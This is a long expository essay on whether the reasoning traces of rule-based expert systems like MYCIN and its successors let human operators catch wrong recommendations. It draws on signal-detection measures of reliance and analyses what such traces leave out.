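# Do the reasoning traces of rule-based decision aids give operators real oversight?

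## Rule-based advice, its reasoning trace, and what oversight means

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules to the facts of a case. Experts and programmers write the rules in advance, each covering a small piece of know-how, and the program combines them when a case comes up. Since the 1970s, developers have built such systems to advise physicians, pilots, military planners and others. In most of these settings a person, the operator, makes the final decision.

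A rule-based system records which rules it applied, and to which facts, to reach a recommendation. This record is the reasoning trace, and people can read it because they can read the rules. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, give the usual argument for showing it, which is that without an explanation, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept even a correct one. But a trace might persuade operators to accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether it does is an empirical question that requires some definitions first.

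### Facts, rules and chaining

A rule-based system has three parts: a database of facts, a set of rules, and a rule engine that matches the rules against the facts. For example, an invented adviser that picks a route for a supply convoy has three rules and three facts: 60 mm of rain fell in the past day, the bridge is rated for 20 tonnes, and the heaviest truck weighs 30 tonnes.

1. If more than 50 mm of rain fell in the past day, then the ford is impassable.
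2. If the heaviest vehicle weighs more than the bridge's rated load, then the bridge is unusable.
3. If the ford is impassable and the bridge is unusable, then recommend the northern road.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine compares the if-part of every rule with the database, finds that Rules 1 and 2 match, and adds their conclusions as new facts. Rule 3 now matches, and the engine issues the recommendation. It stops when no rule adds anything new.

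Backward chaining starts from a conclusion to test, here the northern road. The engine finds the rule that could establish it, Rule 3, and makes that rule's two conditions subgoals. To determine whether the ford is impassable, it uses Rule 1, which requires the rainfall figure. If the database lacks that figure and no rule can supply it, the program asks the operator. It then checks the bridge in the same way. Backward chaining suits a consultation, where each question takes up someone's time, while forward chaining suits a system with a steady feed of sensor data.

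Forward and backward chaining reach the same conclusion, the northern road, through the same three rules. But backward chaining records goals as well as conclusions, so even before the program has concluded anything, it can explain why it needs a piece of information.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, the best-known program of this kind, in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a typical MYCIN rule, which identifies an organism as *Neisseria* if its gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and its shape is round. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which is the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

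MYCIN's explanations began with a command that Edward Shortliffe added to help him find bugs, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project. The command displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. The group noticed that showing physicians the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, added its counterpart HOW, and gave both a proper record to work from.

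That record was the history tree. Each node represented a goal and recorded how the program tried to reach it, either by asking the user or by trying rules. The tree also recorded the outcome of each rule and, where a rule failed, the reason. When a rule needed a fact that the program did not yet have, the search for that fact became a new node underneath.

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had acquired the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the goal was to determine the organism's category. It then listed the conditions already established (a negative gram stain, a rod shape, growth with or without oxygen) and the one still unresolved. If the infection came from outside the hospital, Rule 037 would give strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae,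 a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN gave the next goal up the tree, which was to determine the organism's identity. Rule 003 used the category to do this.

The HOW command goes down the tree, from a conclusion to what supports it. When the physician typed HOW with the number of the line about oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027 with its certainty factors. For the gram stain, it answered that the physician had supplied that fact in reply to question 11. This is useful to an operator, since a typing error at question 11 would undermine every conclusion that depends on that answer.

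The tree can also explain why MYCIN did not reach a particular conclusion. A user who asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus could learn that only Rule 033 could have led to streptococcus, and that the rule required a round organism when this one was a rod. The program does no new medical reasoning to produce these answers. It looks up a node, finds the rule attached to it and fills in a stored English template.

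### Trace, justification and strategy

MYCIN's replies to WHY and HOW are traces. A justification, by contrast, gives the reason for believing that a rule is correct, such as the causal process behind it. The convoy adviser's trace shows that Rule 1 closed the ford because 60 mm exceeds the 50 mm limit. A justification would explain where that limit comes from, perhaps from the way the hills above the ford drain into the river. An officer who knew this could see that the rule fails when the rain falls on the other side of the ridge. A strategy explanation gives the reason for the order of the program's steps, such as why it examined the ford before the bridge.

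MYCIN's rules mostly lacked the justifications, which its developers called "support knowledge", and Clancey's successor program NEOMYCIN set out to explain strategy too.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five overlapping reasons for a program to explain its advice: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The chapter treats persuasion as legitimate because physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice and so must understand it. It covers the search for faults under debugging, as work for the people who build the system, and does not list catching a wrong recommendation at the bedside as a separate reason. An earlier essay by Gorry, which the chapter credits as a strong influence, had gone further, arguing that the program should identify its steps and facts so that an expert could correct them. So people have wanted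 to use the trace both as a check and as a means of persuasion for as long as it has existed.

### What counts as oversight

Definitions of human oversight have become more exact lately, partly because laws now require it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening where necessary to reduce risk, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so merely signing off on a system's output does not qualify.

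Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to stop wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Monitoring also requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. A trace helps make the cues available, but an operator may still miss the one false line among thirty, fail to grasp what follows from it, or lack the authority or time to act.

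Human experts are also an odd choice for this job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often introduce these systems hoping for better decisions than experts make, and then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

An operator who receives one recommendation at a time has oversight if they can accept correct recommendations and detect and reject wrong ones in the time available. Each recommendation has four possible outcomes: the operator accepts correct advice, rejects correct advice (underreliance), accepts wrong advice (overreliance), or rejects wrong advice.

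### A worked example

Suppose an operator receives two comparable sets of 100 recommendations, the first without reasoning traces and the second with them, and 80 in each set are right. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right decision, and rejecting right advice to a wrong one. In practice, a commander who correctly rejects the northern road may still pick the wrong crossing.

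| Outcome | Without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected (error caught) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 74 | 80 |

Correct decisions rise from 74 to 80, but the number of errors caught falls from 10 to 4. The trace would look like a success in a study that reported only the total number of correct decisions.

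Signal-detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two things that are going on. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to oversight. Imagine that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of soundness, weak or strong. Right recommendations leave stronger impressions on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the operator accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, so it expresses how well the operator tells right from wrong. The measure c gives the position of the cut-off, and a negative value means a readiness to accept. If H is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and z the function that converts a share into a position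 on the standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Without the trace, H is 64/80 = 0.80 and F is 10/20 = 0.50, which gives d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c = −0.42. With the trace, H is 76/80 = 0.95 and F is 16/20 = 0.80, which gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 and c = −1.24. The operator accepts 92 recommendations instead of 74 but is no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. With the trace, the operator makes 80 correct decisions, the same number as an operator who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them.

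Whether the trace is still a net gain depends on the stakes and on how often the system is right. The trace prevents 12 wrongful rejections but adds 6 wrongful acceptances, so it helps only if a wrongful acceptance does less than twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection. It does not help if a wrongful acceptance puts a truck in the river and a wrongful rejection causes an hour's detour. At the same acceptance rates, the trace reduces the number of correct decisions when fewer than two-thirds of the recommendations are right. Rule-based systems are most likely to be that inaccurate in cases their designers did not foresee, a weakness engineers call brittleness, and an overseer matters most in those cases.

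### Measuring reliance on real people

Real operators may not have the same bias as the invented one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scheme of hits and false alarms to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people's own judgement conflicted with the advice, they adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. They were too reluctant to accept advice, and they also discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice. Four of the datasets included conditions with explained advice, but these showed no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or readier acceptance. The advice came from machine-learning models, so the results aren't direct evidence about rule traces, but they show why d′ and c should be reported separately.

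Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift closer to the invented one. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, some of them with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations required less evidence before accepting a theme. Their c was 0.19 lower than the unaided group's, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with the recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. However, the "signal" in this experiment was a real theme in the puzzle, not a correct recommendation, so c measures leniency towards themes and only indirectly towards advice. Each person also solved only ten puzzles in the test phase, which is little data for estimating an individual's d′.

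Many studies report cruder figures, such as how often users agreed with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance, eight of which reported this agreement rate. The rate cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because it counts agreement with right and wrong advice alike. In the worked example, it rises from 74% to 92%.

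Another difficulty is that people sometimes agree with advice because they had already reached the same answer. Most of the experiments in the review therefore record a decision both before and after showing the advice. The stricter of the common scoring methods defines overreliance as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice, and correct reliance as abandoning a wrong first answer for right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. The looser method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, regardless of what the person thought beforehand.

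The strict count is the right way to measure whether advice misled somebody, but the loose count is more relevant to oversight, because a wrong recommendation still goes through unchecked even if the operator would have reached the same answer alone.

### Automation bias and situation awareness

Automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, is one possible cause of overreliance. The table above cannot show whether it affected the operator who accepted 16 wrong recommendations. The operator may have stopped looking at the map once the trace appeared, or may have studied both carefully and found a bad argument convincing. These problems need different remedies, and to tell them apart a researcher has to record what the operator looked at as well as what the operator decided.

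Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A convoy commander who has it knows that the river is high, that this closes the ford, and that the water will probably drop by evening. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) names situation awareness as one of two central aspects of effective oversight. The other is warranted trust, which includes judging adequately when to rely on an output and when to reject it. An operator with situation awareness can compare the trace with the actual situation. Without it, the operator can check only whether the steps follow from one another, and a trace built on a wrong rainfall figure will pass that check.

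### What each kind of evidence can measure

Whether operators agree with advice, whether they understand it and whether they catch its errors are three different results, and no single method measures them all equally well. Analyzing the traces can establish whether a trace is faithful (it reports the steps the system actually took) and whether it is complete (it includes everything the operator needs to judge the recommendation). Because this analysis involves no operators, it can show the most they could learn from a trace but not how much they do learn. The same limitation applies to a new explanation method until someone tests it on users.

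Surveys measure what people want from explanations and how well they believe they understand them. Observing people at work shows how often they open an explanation and follow the advice. With either method, researchers can tell whether people were right to accept the advice only if they also know which recommendations were correct.

Controlled experiments can yield all four outcomes, along with d′ and c, because the experimenter plants the errors. But in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Command simulations can put trained people under time pressure and test their situation awareness, though a scenario with only one or two planted errors gives a rough estimate of how many an operator would catch. Accident reports document wrong acceptances and wrong rejections with real consequences. They seldom record how often operators in the same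 post, with the same display, decided correctly, and nobody can calculate H or F without that number.

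## What a rule trace records and what it leaves out

MYCIN's developers expected that rules physicians could read would also teach medical students. William Clancey tested this with GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules and explanation commands. The explanations helped students surprisingly little, so he reexamined the rules to find out why. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, describes what the rules left out. Clancey analysed the text of one program's rules and did not measure anyone's decisions.

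Students also need more explanation than practising physicians do. A specialist could fill in some of the omissions that hampered GUIDON from memory. How much each omission matters for oversight depends on which errors an operator could still catch, and what the operator would already have to know to catch them.

### Three WHYs and the steroids rule

In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN is working on a case of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Its twenty-third question is whether the patient is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times before answering.

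1. MYCIN replies that it wants to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. It wants to know that in order to determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids, which are drugs that dampen the immune system. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them.
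3. It wants to know about the steroids in order to determine which organisms are causing the infection. MYCIN has already established that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial and that only circumstantial evidence is available. By Rule 543, if the patient is also receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

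The physician then answers no.

Each reply to WHY consists of the next rule and the next goal. Steroid use suggests *E. coli* because steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. No rule contains this explanation, so a physician could keep typing WHY and never find it.

In the same case, the trace could also help a physician locate an error. The consultation included no direct question about steroids. MYCIN inferred from the answer to question 23 that the patient was not taking any. If a user later asks whether the program considered steroids, it displays that the fourth condition of Rule 543 was already false, and further questions lead back to Rule 395 and then to question 23. Suppose the patient was in fact taking prednisone, a common corticosteroid. A physician who knew this could trace the error to their own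 answer to question 23, since taking steroids can make a patient a compromised host. But the physician would have to learn about the prednisone from another source and think to ask about steroids.

### Faithful but incomplete

MYCIN's replies are faithful, because the program did use the rules, facts and goals they cite. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe call them an accurate description of a portion of the program's reasoning, and note that a user who wants to understand the overall scheme has to request every rule the program used. Even all of those rules together would lack some of the information a physician needs to judge the advice.

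A programmer can check whether a trace is faithful by comparing it with what the program did, but whether it is complete depends on the reader. An infectious-disease specialist already knows how steroids lead to infection by the body's own bacteria. A junior doctor may not, so a printout that is complete for the specialist can leave out something the junior doctor needs. Clancey observes that a causal explanation can always go a level deeper, and that how deep it should go depends on its purpose and on what the reader already knows.

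In his examples, a trace omits the reason for a rule, the reason for the order of the questions, the purpose of a condition within a rule, and the meaning of a certainty factor. A trace also can't show whether its inputs are correct, because it takes them as given, or what the rules fail to cover, because it can cite only rules that exist.

### The reason for a rule

One of MYCIN's rules forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule doesn't include this explanation. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975 he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. His paper gives the age limit as seven, and neither version contains anything that would help a physician decide which is right.

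The reason for a rule matters most when the rule should be broken. A young child may have an infection that could be fatal without tetracycline. A physician who knows that the rule against the drug exists to prevent stained teeth can decide to accept the staining. The trace shows only a flat prohibition, so a physician relying on it alone can't tell whether the rule protects the child's appearance or the child's life. An operator can catch a generally sound rule giving bad advice in an unusual case, but only with knowledge of pharmacology that the trace does not supply.

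Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example. For *Pseudomonas* in the bloodstream, MYCIN's first choice was carbenicillin combined with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The two drugs act synergistically against serious infections, but the rule leaves out this reason for combining them. A physician might want to drop the aminoglycoside to spare the patient its side effects, and the trace would not show that the patient would lose the benefit of the synergy.

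Many rules do not need a stated reason. Clancey sorts MYCIN's rules into four kinds by what justifies them. Some identify an organism by its properties, some rest on common knowledge (a male patient is not pregnant), and some follow from medical definitions. For rules of these three kinds, naming the kind is usually enough. The fourth kind, causal rules, is harder to explain because these rules depend on a disease process that they do not describe.

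When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not. Others explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Developers who later wanted to store reasons alongside rules therefore had to do more than write down reasons the experts had left out.

### The order of the questions

In another consultation, MYCIN's questions cover, in order, surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, heavy drinking, hospital-acquired infection, signs of epiglottitis, signs of an ear infection, loss of the spleen and burns. At this level, MYCIN has no plan behind the order. It collects the rules that bear on its current goal and tries them in numerical order, which is the order in which the developers entered them. Clancey (1982) calls this order "completely arbitrary" in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based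 Expert System*, an earlier version of the analysis. MYCIN considers alcohol before steroids, for example, because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroids rule is number 543. A physician reading the list would naturally look for a train of thought behind it, because human diagnosticians ask questions to pursue a suspicion.

A rule's author does choose the order of the conditions within it. Rule 543 checks whether the infection is meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial. Clancey listed the order in which MYCIN settles its goals and found a sensible plan, from the general to the specific: is there an infection, is it meningitis, is it bacterial, and which bacteria should the treatment cover? But the plan exists only in the sequence of conditions, so MYCIN cannot explain it.

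This omission does limited harm in MYCIN because the program tries all the relevant rules anyway, so their order rarely changes the conclusion. But a physician may mistake an early question for a sign of what the program is considering. To avoid that mistake, the physician needs some knowledge of how the program works. They also need their own diagnostic plan to notice that an urgent question hasn't come up yet.

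Order matters more in programs that stop at the first rule to succeed, such as ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy at Stanford's cancer clinic. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe two of its rules that matched the same patient but gave different doses of the drug Cytoxan. Rule 80 set the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. ONCOCIN never tried Rule 76, because the developers had marked it as a default, to be used only if the ordinary rules failed. An oncologist who saw only Rule 80 would see no sign that another rule gave a different dose. They could question the choice only if they knew the treatment protocol well enough to notice that the dose was wrong.

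### The purpose of a condition

Rule 535, the alcoholism rule, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Only the last of these five conditions is medical evidence, though all five look like it on the page. The first three set the context, and the program has to settle them before it considers the others. The age condition is a screen that keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol. A physician could easily misread it as a claim that alcohol predisposes only adults to this infection.

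If a 16-year-old patient drinks heavily, the rule still fails on the age condition, so it never leads to a question about alcohol and adds no support for either organism. An operator can catch this error because the history tree records the failed condition. But the physician has to know that the patient drinks and realise that the age limit rests on a social assumption. Clancey remarks that the link between age and alcoholism is not true by definition and ought to carry a certainty factor.

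Other conditions are there for medical reasons. In one rule, a rash of tiny spots is evidence for *Neisseria* if the patient does not have leukaemia, because leukaemia could cause the rash by itself. A physician can reasonably disregard the age condition for a teenager who drinks, but disregarding the leukaemia condition would be a mistake. A trace lists both as numbered conditions in the same format, so the reader needs medical knowledge to tell them apart.

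Even the developers had trouble recovering these purposes. Reorganising MYCIN's rules for its successor, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. Some terms had also drifted in meaning. A "significant" organism had come to mean both that there was evidence of infection and that the culture was free of contamination. A physician who reads the word in a trace may have only one of these meanings in mind.

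### What a certainty factor measures

According to Clancey, the certainty factor attached to a causal rule in MYCIN is a number that generally mixes two judgements: how strongly the finding is associated with the organism, and how important it is to consider that organism when choosing drugs. The number looks like a probability, but a rule writer could raise it for a rare but deadly infection so that nobody would overlook the infection.

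Another MYCIN rule, for patients with very few white blood cells, gives 0.75 for *E. coli* and 0.5 each for *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. If only one organism causes the infection, these numbers cannot be probabilities, because they add up to 1.75. A physician also cannot tell how much of the 0.5 for *Pseudomonas* reflects its frequency and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

This can lead a careful physician to count the danger twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organism causes 5% of such infections and the author assigned it 0.2 because it is dangerous. The physician judges that missing it would do ten times as much harm as treating for it needlessly, so treatment is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. At the true figure of 5%, the physician would not treat. If they read the 0.2 as a 20% chance, they will treat, because they have counted the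 danger both in the author's number and in their own weighing of harms.

A physician with local infection statistics could notice that 0.2 is well above the organism's actual frequency. But the trace does not show whether the author made a mistake or set the number high as a deliberate warning, so changing it could correct an error or remove a justified precaution. The physician would have to ask the author to find out which.

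### Whether the inputs are right

The remaining two omissions would persist even if developers recorded a reason for every rule, condition and number. Both are easiest to see in an invented rule for an air-defence system that classifies tracks. A track is the system's record of one moving object on its radar.

*If a track does not reply to the identification signal, and is flying faster than 400 knots, and is descending towards the base, then classify it as hostile (0.8).*

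An aircraft approaches at 450 knots, and the system classifies it as hostile. The trace lists the three conditions as satisfied, but any of them could be false. The aircraft may have replied with a code that nobody had loaded into the base's equipment that morning. The system may have attached one aircraft's altitude readings to another's track, making a climbing airliner appear to be descending. The trace is the same whether or not such errors occurred, because it records only the values the rule received, not how the sensors produced them.

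MYCIN's traces likewise stop at the answers the physician typed. The program checked some of its inputs, but only where someone had written a rule to do so. Rule 006, which Scott and colleagues print, applies to cultures from a normally sterile source such as blood. If the laboratory has definitely identified one of three particular bacteria in the culture, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is a contaminant. The rule addresses contamination but would not detect a mislabelled sample.

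The air-defence operator can still catch a bad reading by checking a second source. Another radar might show the aircraft climbing, or its pilot might answer on the radio. The trace helps by narrowing the search to three readings, but checking them takes time. If an aircraft flying at 450 knots is 30 nautical miles away when the classification appears, it will arrive in four minutes, and the operator has to decide before then.

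### Rules that nobody wrote

Now suppose all three readings are correct, but the aircraft is friendly. Its identification equipment has failed, and it is coming home through a corridor reserved for aircraft in that condition. The rule base should contain an exception for the corridor, but nobody wrote one, so the trace is identical to the one for a real attacker.

A program records when a rule fails, which is how MYCIN could explain why it had ruled out streptococcus, but it has no record of a rule that was never written. To catch such a gap, the operator has to notice that the trace never mentions the aircraft's position, and has to know where the corridor is and which aircraft are due back. This is harder than spotting a false line, because every line in the trace is true. The Patriot missile shootdowns raise the same difficulty with real aircraft.

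MYCIN's developers gave the example of a form of meningitis, caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, that appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to travel to the San Joaquin Valley to be exposed, but newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus to them. Clancey notes that MYCIN could not diagnose cases like this with its rules. A human expert still could, because the disease was spreading by its usual mechanism and only the route had changed. So an operator can catch this kind of error by knowing how the disease works and that something unusual has happened outside the hospital.

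Developers can find some missing rules automatically. Suwa and colleagues built a checker for ONCOCIN that takes all the rules for one decision, finds the factors they use and lists every combination of values. In their example, the dose of Cytoxan depends on three factors: whether blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of treatment, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each factor has two values, so there are eight combinations. The checker found no rule for two of them and flagged them as possible missing rules. During ONCOCIN's development, it found gaps that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

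The method works only if someone can list the circumstances in which a decision arises. The checker builds its table from factors that existing rules already mention. If no rule for this dose mentioned the patient's kidney function, the checker would not suggest one that did, and if no rule for classifying tracks mentioned position, it would not propose the corridor exception. It also proposes rules for impossible combinations, so an expert has to review the results. A clean result means that the rules cover every combination of the factors their authors thought of, so the operator still has to watch for other factors.

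### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1983 Clancey treated a justification as the causal and social context that makes a rule correct, and regarded the lack of it as a defect that better programs could repair. By 1993 he instead called it a "design rationale", an account of why people built the model as they did and where the previous version had fallen short in use. He argued that a justification does not prove a rule correct, because people can come up with any number of reasons for or against the rule as circumstances change.

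His 1983 article already included an example of a sound rule with a false reason. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited that explanation, but the sign remained useful. Even a true reason may not settle a rule's details. The fact that tetracycline discolours growing teeth does not by itself determine whether the age limit should be seven or eight.

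A fuller explanation that justifies the rule gives the operator another claim to check, and that claim may be wrong or may have been written after the rule. A record of how the rule was designed and tested may be more useful for catching errors. In the air-defence example, such a record might show that the designers chose 400 knots to exclude light aircraft and tested the rule only on aircraft with working identification equipment. An operator who read that would know when to distrust the classification.

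Clancey also rejected the assumption, which he had shared, that experts had the knowledge and users lacked it. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but in 1993 he wrote that it would have been more accurate to call it the team's representations of what three physicians knew. A student needed to learn how such a model relates to the parts of medical practice that nobody has formalised, including what a classification of diseases glosses over and how to recognise when its simplifications mislead.

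Clancey had no results to report, but he described the experiment he would have run in 1975 if he had held these views then. He would have given medical students the original MYCIN and a set of cases that showed what it could do, then challenged them to defeat it by finding new cases in the clinic and explaining why it failed. The students would have practised finding the program's errors, whereas GUIDON had set out to teach them its rules.

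## Explanations that add what the trace lacks

Clancey's experiment with the students would not have changed MYCIN's explanations. In the early 1980s, he and others tried to improve such explanations by storing knowledge that the rules leave out, and researchers in automated planning later worked on the same problem. These methods supply causes, design decisions, strategies or comparisons with other plans. Someone has to write down all this extra knowledge, and a recommendation can still be wrong even when its explanation is good.

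### Causes, at a chosen level of detail

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that stores medical findings in a network and labels the links between them, for example as running from cause to effect. In their main example, an overactive parathyroid gland (hyperparathyroidism) leads to kidney stones in seven steps. The gland raises the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, which stimulates cells that break down bone. The bone releases calcium into the blood, some of it passes into the urine, and stones form.

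The prototype uses numbers to choose which steps to mention. The developer scores each concept for complexity and importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. An explanation includes the two ends of the chain and any concept whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and two points above it. A user at level 3 reads about only one intermediate step, high blood calcium, which has a complexity of 3. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises to 7, which adds bone breakdown (6) and urinary calcium (7). High importance overrides the limits, so a user at level 6 still reads about blood calcium, which has an importance of 8.

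Where the program skips a step, it joins the neighbouring ones with a broader statement. This is easier to read but can hide a weak inference. The step from urinary calcium to calcium stones has a certainty factor of only 0.5, and the sample replies don't print it. Wallis and Shortliffe also say they simplified the chain by leaving out the hormone's effect on the kidney, which works in the opposite direction. A physician who assumed the chain was complete would miss a reason to doubt it.

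Another of their examples would do more to help a physician catch an error. Bilirubin (a bile pigment) in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. When a user asks why, the program gives the causal process and a warning that inferring the cause from the effect is less certain. The mother's blood could have entered the fluid through an injury or an earlier amniocentesis (a needle sample of the fluid), which would also raise bilirubin. A physician who knows that the patient had an amniocentesis last week has a specific reason to question the conclusion.

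This approach takes a lot of manual work, because developers must score every concept and write a short justification for each step they choose not to break down further.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system of the same name that keeps the reasons used to build a program. Swartout had worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program for helping physicians set doses of digitalis. This heart drug is hard to administer because the toxic dose is close to the useful one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how the Advisor calculated a figure, why it recommended reducing a dose and what its questions meant. The Advisor could answer questions about how by translating its own code into English, but not questions about why, because its programmers had used the medical reasons to write the code but had not recorded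 them.

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. The automatic programmer, which he calls the Writer, draws on a domain model of causal facts and on domain principles, which are general methods for getting things done. It works as follows:

1. The Writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into subgoals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
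2. It finds a principle for that subgoal: if some finding adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, reduce the dose when the finding is present.
3. It searches the causal model for findings that fit. Low potassium and high calcium both do. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm.
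4. It writes a dose check for each finding and stores the principle and the matching facts in a tree, the refinement structure.

When a physician asks why the finished program needs the potassium level, the program goes up the tree and explains the shared effect on the heart and the reduction in dose. If it asks for the calcium level next, its explanation is shorter and points out the analogy with potassium. The justification is faithful because these reasons produced the code. Explanations that programmers type in by hand may not be faithful, since somebody can change the code and forget to update the text.

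Rebuilding the Advisor in this way exposed a mistake. The old program multiplied the dose by 0.67 for patients with myxoedema, a disease of low thyroid function, because it classed the disease, like low potassium, as increasing sensitivity to digitalis. The new causal model did not support that classification. Swartout's team went back to the medical literature and found that myxoedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The old trace had shown the factor of 0.67 accurately but contained no reason to question it.

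But the developers found this error, not a physician reading an explanation. They found it through a requirement that the effects of the drug and the finding be at least additive. Swartout concedes that XPLAIN can't explain such requirements to users, even though the requirements involve medical knowledge.

The numbers also remain unexplained. The old Advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was above 10, while Swartout's sample output from the new one uses a factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 11. The causal explanation fits both versions, so a physician couldn't use it to detect a wrong threshold. The program also can't indicate how much it matters to follow its advice exactly. If it recommends at 11 pm that the next dose be given in three hours, following that advice means waking the patient at 2 am. Digitalis acts slowly enough that a few hours either way make little difference, but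 the physician has to know that already.

Somebody must formalise a field's facts and methods before the Writer can use them, and Swartout had rebuilt only the major portions of the Advisor. He suspected there was no easier way to get explanations based on an understanding of the program, because explaining a program requires much the same knowledge as writing it.

### NEOMYCIN and the reason for a question

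MYCIN's rules left the diagnostic plan implicit, whereas NEOMYCIN states it separately. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes NEOMYCIN's 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules about what to do next. Under one metarule, if the program is considering a new finding and could ask about a feature that characterises it, the program asks. No task or metarule mentions medicine, so the same strategy might work in other fields.

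In a sample consultation with NEOMYCIN, a 42-year-old woman has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. It replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. When it asks about fever, it explains that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection. Later it asks whether she has recently been in hospital, and explains that it is rounding out the picture by looking generally into her medical history.

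A physician can therefore tell a routine question from one that follows up a suspicion, which MYCIN's trace did not allow. The HOW command also lists what the program has done towards a task, what it is doing now and what it will do next. Someone reading the list for tuberculosis could notice that the program had not yet considered an important piece of evidence.

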